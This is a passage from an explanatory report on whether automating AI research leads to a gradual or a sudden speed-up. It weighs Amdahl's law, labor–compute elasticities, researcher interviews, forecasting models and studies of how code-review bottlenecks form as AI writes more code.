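People who believe in the threshold can also account for the human step through χ. Burtsev notes that human review may become a bottleneck as the volume of research rises, which would make closure depend on scale, but his simulations leave this out and let closure rise smoothly as AI improves. If a hundred reviewers can approve only so many results a week, the fraction approved falls as agents produce more, and R could stay below 1 until the reviewers' approval is no longer required. Whether feedback can become self-sustaining with people in the loop depends on how quickly they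 can review AI's output.

### How AI researchers picture the path

Many researchers describe something like the gradual path. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from the leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same progression, which the paper divides into three stages. AI first speeds up researchers who still oversee everything, then handles parts of the research by itself while people set the direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle.

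One scientist at a leading AI company called the change "much more gradual", objecting to the idea that automated research is wholly absent today and will suddenly start working when someone tries it. Another scientist at a leading AI company spoke of a possible "quantum leap" between today's systems and automated research. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas.

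Fifteen of the 25 distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was in judging ideas, because AI can produce them in bulk but even experts with decades of experience find it hard to pick out the good ones.

The sample is small and can't show how common any view is. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and recommendations. Both main groups also have incentives to lean the way they do. Some participants pointed out that AI companies gain from exaggerating their progress to investors, and others that academics can damage their reputations by talking about intelligence explosions at all.

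A year earlier, Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, had asked eight researchers similar questions for Epoch AI. All eight expected automation in the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, with people still forming hypotheses and analyzing results. They disagreed about how much partial automation would matter. Two predicted that within five years agents would build and run experiments from a plain description, which could cover half or more of their own work. Another regarded a productivity gain of 20–50% as an extremely optimistic upper bound.

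These researchers correctly predicted which work would be automated first, but mostly expected it to happen later than it did. By 2026, agents were building and running experiments from written instructions. That fits the claim that AI takes over research steps in a rough order, starting with those a computer can check. It also means the last steps to be automated are the ones the researchers considered hardest.

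### The threshold view's reply

Someone who believes in the threshold can accept nearly all of this. AI may well take over the human steps one at a time, and a company may pass parity without any clear signal. But the effect of removing a human step still depends on how many remain.

The invented company in the table shows how. Suppose the pace its AI could manage alone doubles every four months. It then takes about 13 months to go from parity, where that pace is 1, to supremacy, where it is 10. During those months the company's actual pace rises only from 8 to 10, because people hold it back. The pace doesn't jump when the company leaves people out, since it is 10 either way. But a year later, if the company has enough chips, the pace is 80. The AI improved at a steady rate throughout, but the company's progress sped up sharply once people were no longer involved.

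Two of the people Field and colleagues interviewed made this argument. A scientist at a leading company called human time a massive constraint on progress and thought it "will drop out" once models can reliably judge their own answers. A professor expected companies to try every means of removing people once people became the bottleneck.

The milestones could also come close together. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that at parity there would effectively be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands, and that supremacy would follow within another year. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and about 26% for his much stricter version of full automation, so he thought that if parity came by then, full automation probably would too. His median estimate of the time from parity to an AI that beats top human experts at practically any research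 done remotely was about 1.75 years.

The sharp bend in the invented company's progress depends on the assumption that people hold the pace near 10 until the day they leave. If a large amount of AI work can make up for a small shortage of human judgment, as it did to some extent in Greenblatt's projects, the pace would already be well above 10 by then, and the bend would be gentler.

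## The case that experiments and computing power become the limit

The invented company's pace could reach 80 a year once people stopped holding it back, but only if the company had enough chips. Some researchers think it wouldn't. A new idea for training models is worth little until somebody tests it, and testing takes chips and time. If a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million AI researchers, it has far more ideas to test and the same data centers to test them in. On this view, taking people out of research matters less than it seems, because agents that used to wait for a person's answer will wait for experiment results instead.

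*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly produce a released model. The other 10% went to the final training runs for released models.

### What extra labor is worth on a fixed stock of chips

A simple formula expresses the trade-off:

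pace = labor^a × compute^(1−a)

Pace, labor and compute are multiples of today's levels, so a labor of 4 means researchers get four times as much done as they do now. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labor counts compared with computing power. A company with ten times as much of both goes ten times as fast. With ten times the labor and the same chips, its pace rises less, and a determines how much less. This is the middle case, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Extra labor always helps, but each equal gain in pace requires more labor than the last.

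In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a, the exponent on labor, is about 0.55. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this guess to explain why AI can greatly multiply what researchers' labor achieves (the researcher uplift) but speed up research much less. With this exponent, doubling the pace through labor alone takes about 3.5 times the labor, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. A hundred times the labor gives about 12.6 times the pace.

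| Labor, with compute fixed | Pace if a = 0.3 | Pace if a = 0.55 | Pace if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 12.6 | 25 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 45 | 126 |

Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponent and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. He also trusts the formula only for increases of up to about 30 times, and the last two rows exceed that. At 30 times, the formula gives a pace of 6.5.

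The formula covers research on algorithms and other software. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which extra labor doesn't speed up. He estimates that four times the labor makes overall AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast, and that doubling the speed of progress takes 5.3 times the labor.

In the threshold calculation, automating the first 90% of the work made a project about 10 times faster, and automating the rest made it another 100 times faster. If those numbers describe only the labor, and the company has no more chips than before, the project speeds up by only about 3.5 times and then another 13 times. Automating the last tenth of the work still gives a larger speedup than automating everything before it, but the speedup is far smaller than 100 times.

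In practice, companies keep buying chips. Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself would speed up research about 1.6 times a year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years and researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go 5.1 times as fast, with chips contributing slightly more than labor. Growth in computing power could slow down, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

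### When labor can hardly replace compute

Labor and compute may replace each other much less easily than this formula assumes. If a method has to run on 10,000 chips for a week before anyone knows whether it works, no amount of thinking beforehand will get the answer on Monday. Economists allow for this with a more general formula:

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the simple one above with a = 0.5. When ρ is below 0, the pace has a ceiling that no amount of labor can raise. Tom Davidson calculated these ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The middle columns of the table come from the same formula.

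| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with a million times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 6.8 | 46 | about 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law, with half of the work waiting for experiments instead of people. The company would gain almost nothing from its second hundredfold increase in labor, whether or not people still took part. At 0.83, it would still gain a great deal from the second increase, and its gain from the first would be more than half as large as in the middle case.

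A ceiling would also stop the feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find, so progress slows once extra labor no longer raises the pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress could explode. If the elasticity is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, it can explode only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier that a constant human staff could have set off the explosion by itself, which they find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is at least possible.

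### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu also made the most direct estimates of the elasticity, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the two replace each other easily, companies should have responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, and they did. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labor and compute are good substitutes.

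Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, allowing that researchers may need to run tests on models close to the size of their company's largest. Those largest models grew so fast that, even with cheaper chips, the price of each such test rose faster than wages. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra labor without extra experiments adds nothing.

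So the same 27 data points support either extreme, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute over time, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly so. Whitfill and Wu urge caution about the results, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls them inconclusive.

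If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share spent on chips should reflect how much chips contribute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put that share at roughly two-thirds, which makes *a*, the exponent on labor, about one-third. Doubling the pace would then take eight times the labor, and a hundred times the labor would give only 4.6 times the pace. On this assumption, they divide their estimates of *r*, which determines whether software doublings get faster or slower, by three. The results are all below 1, so a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips would slow down even though adding labor would always raise the pace.

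Anthropic seems to think labor matters even less. When its staff reported in April 2026 that the Mythos Preview model had made them about four times as productive, the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain. By Greenblatt's arithmetic, *a* would then be about 0.25. He is very skeptical of Anthropic's figure and says in Redwood Research's post that the AI Futures Project's model would require a gain of about eight times. Anthropic's survey may also have measured something looser than the labor in his formula, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

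Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, while compute grew as usual. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take. They guessed that AI would progress at 2 to 20 times the normal rate, but stressed how unsure they were. With 900 times the labor and an *a* of 0.55, the formula gives 42 times the normal rate. But extra copies add less than extra speed does, and if only the thirtyfold speed counted, the formula would give 6.5 times, which is within the researchers' range.

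So nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity, and some models do not address it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, examines when AI labor can replace human labor and leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research.

### Erdil's odds

Ege Erdil doubts that this feedback loop will produce a rapid takeoff. He told Patel in November 2026 that he and Daniel Kokotajlo differ mainly in how much they believe in a takeoff driven by software alone, with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence that the loop would run for many orders of magnitude before stalling. He therefore gives a rapid takeoff a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. In his summary of the discussion, Patel puts Erdil at around 20% for AI more competent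 than any human expert before 2029, and gives 2040 as Erdil's median date for full automation.

Erdil's example of a takeoff, ten years of progress in six months, is 20 times the normal pace. Reaching it would take about 230 times today's labor if a is 0.55, and about 8,000 times if a is one-third. A company with millions of AI researchers might have enough labor in either case. At an elasticity of 0.71, no amount of labor would be enough. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so sustaining the pace would take more labor.

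His estimate is still high for a skeptic. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that a one-in-five chance is enough that the world needs a plan.

### Newman's objection to AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, assumed that AI would speed up AI research by increasing factors, from the 25-fold that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from fully automated research to 250-fold and 2,000-fold with later systems. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman (2025) added up the scenario's median estimates and found that, without such speed-ups, people would need well over a century to reach superintelligence.

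Newman objected that speed-ups this large need AI to accelerate nearly every part of the work. Researchers design and run experiments, but they also collect and clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs and check models for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. The scenario's answer was that an AI that picked much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress even if it ran them no faster than people do. Newman replied that this works only if progress is the product of a few factors, whereas AI research involves many different activities, and that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speed-ups as small as twofold.

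In the comments, Greenblatt asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times normal speed. Greenblatt expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster, yet Newman's arguments seemed to apply to mathematics too. Newman had said little about computing power, which AI researchers need but mathematicians hardly do. Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law rested mostly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. The superhuman researcher was supposed to do everything that people at an AI company do to improve AI's research skills, so no slow human activity would be left.

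This concession applies only to full automation. Before that point, the left-over activities are real, and the need for experiments remains even afterwards.

Newman's picture of what AI tools can do is now out of date. His example of a task that AI could speed up massively was coding simple, stereotypical video games, and *AI 2027* put the total effect of AI on research at between 3% and 30%. By November 2026 the measured effect at Anthropic was about 70%. Newman had said that modest gains across a steadily widening range of tasks would count against his objections, and much of that has happened. The very large factors he doubted remain untested, because a 70% gain is a factor of 1.7, which is still below the level at which he expected bottlenecks to appear.

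### Lambert's brakes

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who helped to build the Tülu 3 model, made a broader case against *AI 2027* in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, also from 2025. He named several brakes:

- AI companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for new data that closely resembles them, so a steep rise in scores doesn't mean that intelligence in general is rising as steeply.
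- AI research has no simple score to optimize. DeepMind's AlphaGo far surpassed people at the board game Go because the game was its whole world, whereas researchers poke around in data and start large training runs on a hunch. Lambert's team found by luck that a small dataset for following instructions also improved its model's mathematics.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, may spread to new fields slowly, as it has in robotics.
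- Chips are scarce. Companies need them to serve customers and to pursue fairly certain gains for the next model, so Lambert thought they were unlikely to give AI researchers free rein over billions of dollars' worth.

He also asked, as many did at the time, why AI had made no discoveries despite having read so much. AI systems have since found new results in mathematics, and Wen and colleagues' agents beat human researchers on a research problem. Lambert's suggestion that research might be slowing down hasn't held up either, at least at Anthropic.

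More recent evidence complicates his point about chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share may have started out tiny, and people still decide how most of the compute is used. But OpenAI probably would not have given AI labor a growing share of its scarce compute if it thought that a shortage of chips for experiments was the only thing holding it back.

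In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert updates his view, accepting that AI is improving AI research and that coding assistants have overturned many earlier claims about how hard it is to build AI systems. He still doesn't expect a fast takeoff. The remaining constraints depend on judgment, data and chips, and they could slow progress without stopping it.

### How abundant labor could save compute

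The usual reply to the compute argument is that companies waste many of their experiments. The researchers interviewed in 2024 described experiments that began with a misunderstanding and showed that the question made no sense, and runs that continued for days after they had clearly failed. If AI systems could watch every run, catch subtle bugs beforehand and make each experiment as informative as the best ones are today, the same chips would produce more knowledge. One of the five researchers guessed that a few experiments provide most of the value, so choosing better would help a lot. Another thought that people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do.

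AI researchers could also run smaller experiments, which use less compute. The main limit on these is often the time it takes to code them, and abundant labor removes that limit. Some work, such as building better tools and instructions around an existing model, needs little compute at all.

Small experiments can mislead, however. One interviewee pointed out that training a model on people's preferences helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that better methods made the main stage of training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest ones. Some methods help only in very large training runs, so a company might find one and lack the chips to use it. Researchers may also have found methods suited to large models because those were the models they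 were building.

Forethought's essay on bottlenecks adds that better software lets a fixed number of chips run more experiments. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is a serious problem for the strictest version of the compute argument, including the −0.10 estimate, but less of a problem for an elasticity somewhat below 1.

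Davidson also doubts that estimates from other industries apply. Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7, as a sign that a software explosion would end early. Such estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changes by about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. The elasticity also tends to be higher over longer periods, as firms reorganize, and fast AI researchers might reorganize in weeks. Davidson thinks it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up software progress by less than 10 times, which would rule out an elasticity of 0.7.

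He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. A value in that range would leave the early part of an explosion mostly intact but could stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could make training at least 100,000 times as efficient in under a year. Erdil gives a similar estimate of 10–20%, but for a smaller jump.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland respond to this argument by considering the reverse case, an AI company with the same total compute as today's but fewer researchers and much less time to think. If that company would make far less progress, they argue, then one with many more and much faster researchers should make far more.

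This is a good challenge to the view that labor hardly matters, but it doesn't settle how much extra labor would help. In the strictest row of the table, where the elasticity is 0.5, a company that lost nine-tenths of its labor would go 5.5 times slower, while one with ten times the labor would go only 1.8 times faster. Both halves of the thought experiment can be true if today's companies are close to the point where extra labor stops helping.

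### Tests that could separate the cases

AI companies could settle much of this by experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a company give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Varying human labor this way would be expensive, so the company could vary the amount of AI labor instead. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

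The survey would probably not be enough. By the formula above, doubling the labor multiplies the pace by 1.41 if the elasticity is 1 and by 1.33 if it is 0.5, and no manager could reliably judge that difference. Ten times the labor multiplies the pace by 3.2 or 1.8, and a hundred times the labor multiplies it by 10 or 2. Only a large change in labor separates the two cases, and until recently no company could have tried one. Now a company could give one team a hundred times as many agents as another, with the same amount of compute for experiments, and compare their progress.

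Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to test how often a method that works in small training runs still works in large ones. If it usually does, compute is less of a bottleneck than it appears. They acknowledge that only a few companies could run the largest tests, because these need as much compute as training the biggest models.

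## How far the remaining human steps limit the gains

Even a company with all the chips it wanted could find its research held up by steps that need people. By Amdahl's formula, a project can speed up by at most 1/h, where h is the share of the original work that still needs a person. People who believe in a threshold and people who expect gradual change can both accept this cap, but they disagree about how h shrinks, which determines whether the cap rises smoothly or disappears suddenly.

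### Two ways for the human share to shrink

Suppose that people still do half of the work at an AI company, and that AI does the other half in almost no time. In one hypothetical future, the human share halves every six months, and in another it falls by ten percentage points every six months.

| Time | Human share, halving | Cap on speed-up | Human share, equal steps | Cap on speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
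| Start | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 6 months | 25% | 4 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 12.5% | 8 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 18 months | 6.3% | 16 | 20% | 5 |
| 2 years | 3.1% | 32 | 10% | 10 |
| 2.5 years | 1.6% | 64 | 0% | none |

If the human share of the work halves every six months, the cap doubles at the same pace. After five years it would be about 2,000, and people would still be doing a tiny part of the work. If the human share instead falls by ten percentage points every six months, the cap rises slowly for two years and disappears in the next six months, when AI takes over the last ten points of human work.

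Expecting the human share of the work to fall in equal steps would make sense if research were a fixed list of tasks and AI learned them at a steady rate. Expecting it to halve repeatedly makes more sense if each improvement removes part of the remaining human work, so that an agent that needed eight corrections a day needs four, then two. The share could also stop falling if people keep the job of deciding what they want, as John Schulman expects. If that job takes 2% of the original work, the gain stays capped at 50 times.

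### A forecast in which people never quite drop out

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa makes an assumption close to the halving case. His model represents the effect of automation on human labor with one fraction:

labor on each remaining task = L / (1 − f)

Kwa assumes that AI does a fraction f of research tasks, quickly enough that they never hold up the rest. People work only on the remaining tasks, so once AI does half of all tasks, 100 researchers put as much work into each remaining one as 200 would have before. The multiplier on human labor is therefore 1/(1 − f), which is Amdahl's cap. Kwa then combines this labor with computing power, giving labor only 12–35% of the weight, so even a tenfold labor multiplier would speed up research by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2.2.

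In the model, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa uses this curve because he thinks that once AI does more than half of the work, each gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. Under his starting assumptions about the growth of computing power and software efficiency, the human share would eventually halve every 5 to 14 months.

Kwa's median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research in 2032. In most of his simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. He deliberately ruled out full automation, so the simulations show that an enormous acceleration doesn't require it. They don't show that such an acceleration is likely, because they depend on that assumption and on eight parameters he chose by educated guesswork.

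The AI Futures Project's model uses the same kind of curve but lets it level off at 105%. AI can't do more than all of the coding, so the extra 5% means it reaches 100% at a definite level of capability. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but it matters a great deal. In the table, one round of improvement is the gain in capability that raises AI's share of the tasks from 50% to 73% in Kwa's version.

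| Rounds of improvement | Cap if the curve levels off at 100% | Cap if it levels off at 105% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 21 | none |

The two columns are nearly the same at first. Kwa put f at 25–50% in January 2026, before the table starts, so the two curves couldn't be told apart from the data available then.

### When AI work can make up for missing human work

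The general formula for labor and computing power also works for different kinds of research work, where it relaxes Amdahl's assumption that one can't replace another. Economists call it the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. For a researcher who spends her time on coding and on everything else, it is

output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

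*Code* and *other* are the amounts of each kind of work, as multiples of what she did before AI. β is the share of her time that used to go to coding, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Output is an average of the two amounts. When σ is low, the average stays close to the smaller amount, so even a large increase in code can't make up for a lack of judgment. When σ is high, it is closer to an ordinary average.

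Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and she now produces eight times as much code but the same amount of everything else. Her overall output doesn't rise at all if σ is 0. It rises to 1.8 times its earlier level if σ is 0.5, 2.8 times if σ is 1, and 3.7 times if σ is 2.

She would probably do better than that, because faster coding frees hours that she can spend on whatever is scarce. If she always divides her time in the best way and AI does its part instantly, the cap on her speed-up is

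(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)) for σ below 1

| Human share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 16 | none |
| 10% | 10 | 22 | 100 | 10,000 | none |
| 1% | 100 | 460 | 10,000 | 100 million | none |

The σ = 0 column is Amdahl's law. (With labor and chips, an elasticity of 0.5 was already enough to give Amdahl's law, because labor can't turn into chips. A researcher's hours can move from one task to another, which loosens the cap.)

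At σ = 0.5, if the human share halves every six months, the cap quadruples every six months, still without a kink. If the share falls in equal steps, the cap rises from 4 to 6.3, 11, 25 and 100 before it disappears. That is still a break, but research could already be up to 100 times as fast by then, and a shortage of experiment compute would probably have slowed it long before. If σ is 1 or more, there is no cap, even while people do half of the work. The case for a threshold therefore depends on σ being well below 1.

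### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's main codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In July, Kwa calculated the researcher uplift implied by that figure. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. He also tried other elasticities.

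| Elasticity (σ) | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other research work, because the eightfold figure reflects both how fast people code and how much time they choose to spend on it. If code is of little use without the other work, researchers stop coding once they have enough and turn to the rest. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If code can replace the other work, they spend nearly all day coding, so a much smaller gain in speed is enough. The gain in speed is larger in the first case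 but worth less per hour, so the uplift is almost the same in both.

The estimate depends little on σ partly because Anthropic's reported growth in code output happens to be close to e², or about 7.4 times, where the effect of σ nearly cancels out. If the company had reported a twentyfold increase, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2.

The calculation also rules out strict complementarity, the case where σ is 0 and researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time at all, a researcher could at most double her time on the other half of the job. Her output and the amount of code she could use would then at most double, so she could not use eight times as much code. Kwa puts σ at 0.5 or above, because a lower value would mean that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times faster and spend less than 17% of their time coding.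 He finds that implausible, but he has no data on how they spend their time.

Kwa's weakest assumption is about the value of a line of code, since AI may write more lines for the same function. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With the middle estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person falls to 4.4-fold, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code gives an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when output per person began rising from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026.

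Researchers may also be writing code that nobody needed. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and one redid a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. They would never have done either by hand. People may code more than their research requires because coding with agents can be fun. The formula, however, assumes that they divide their time as well as possible.

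METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People tend to overestimate AI's help in such surveys, and this sample was not from Anthropic. Still, this gap is what one would expect if much of the extra output is worth little.

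Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His evidence against strict complementarity depends on how much of the extra code was useful. If three-quarters of the extra lines were padding, useful code would have grown less than threefold, and a rather low elasticity would again be consistent with the evidence.

### Jones's model of unautomated tasks

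*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), also uses an elasticity of 0.5 as its main case. It models research of any kind as a set of tasks done by machines or people, which a laboratory with a fixed budget combines through a CES function. Progress depends on how many tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how strongly the other tasks limit it.

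Jones starts with a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines, roughly the non-labor share of American research spending. If the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still do everything else and the laboratory would spend almost its whole budget on those people. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, because the rest need things like microscopes and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

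The gains grow much larger when AI also takes over tasks from people. With infinitely good machines, progress is 4 times as fast if AI takes a quarter of the human tasks, 9 times if it takes half, 225 times if it takes 90%, and 22,500 times if it takes 99%. So Jones thinks the breadth of automation matters more than how brilliant the AI is. A data center full of geniuses would not speed up progress tenfold if it could do no more than half of the human tasks. But tenfold progress doesn't require full automation. If AI took over 80% of the human tasks, making the machines about ten times as productive would be enough.

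This fits a gradual change with most of the gains near the end. Jones's evidence for the elasticity is weaker than his model. It comes mainly from an earlier study of how people's abilities combine on teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and that study didn't cover machines. He also notes that a computer can do a calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up to match. This is a fair warning about automating one narrow task, but AI systems are taking over many tasks at once. His figures also leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so he expects smaller long-run gains in fields where progress is exponential.

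### Work that piles up before human steps

If human steps slow the rest of the work, finished AI work should pile up waiting for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found such a backlog at a mid-sized software company that gave its staff unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the main version.

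The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Part of that increase would have happened without AI, and the study's preferred estimate is that AI itself multiplied the number by 1.46.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. After adjusting for size, pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than others by the same author in the same month. The company handled the extra work by letting more pull requests skip human review, rather than by reviewing faster. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell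 from 39% to 21%.

This supports the claim that human steps become the bottleneck, but it also shows how quickly a company can drop one. Quality didn't visibly suffer. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-written code. These measures would miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody understands any more. If review was catching such problems, the company will have to deal with them later, but if it was mostly a formality, it was slowing the work unnecessarily.

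Something similar is happening in AI research itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears if each contributor counts equally, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", whose work shows the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

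Using AI for code review doesn't always relieve human reviewers. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review found it no easier than others to keep up with the volume. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and it now uses an automated reviewer to check every proposed change. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that led to earlier incidents on its website.

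In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The gains from AI shrank at every stage between writing code and releasing finished software.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits (saved sets of changes) | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
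| Autocomplete, which suggests code as one types | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents that a developer supervises | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |

Adding autonomous agents brought the total gain to 180% for commits, 50% for projects, and 30% for releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of constant elasticity of substitution (CES) functions, one for each stage, and find that an elasticity of 0.25 fits best. By their formula, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did all the later stages as before.

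Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, more than twice that limit. Demirer and colleagues had fitted the model to autocomplete, which helps only with typing, whereas agents also help assemble commits and pull requests. As AI moved into later stages, the bottleneck moved further along the chain, as the gradual view predicts. But most of the gain still disappeared before release. Release counts also miss any growth in what each release contains, and many of these developers were not working for a company that urgently needed the next version.

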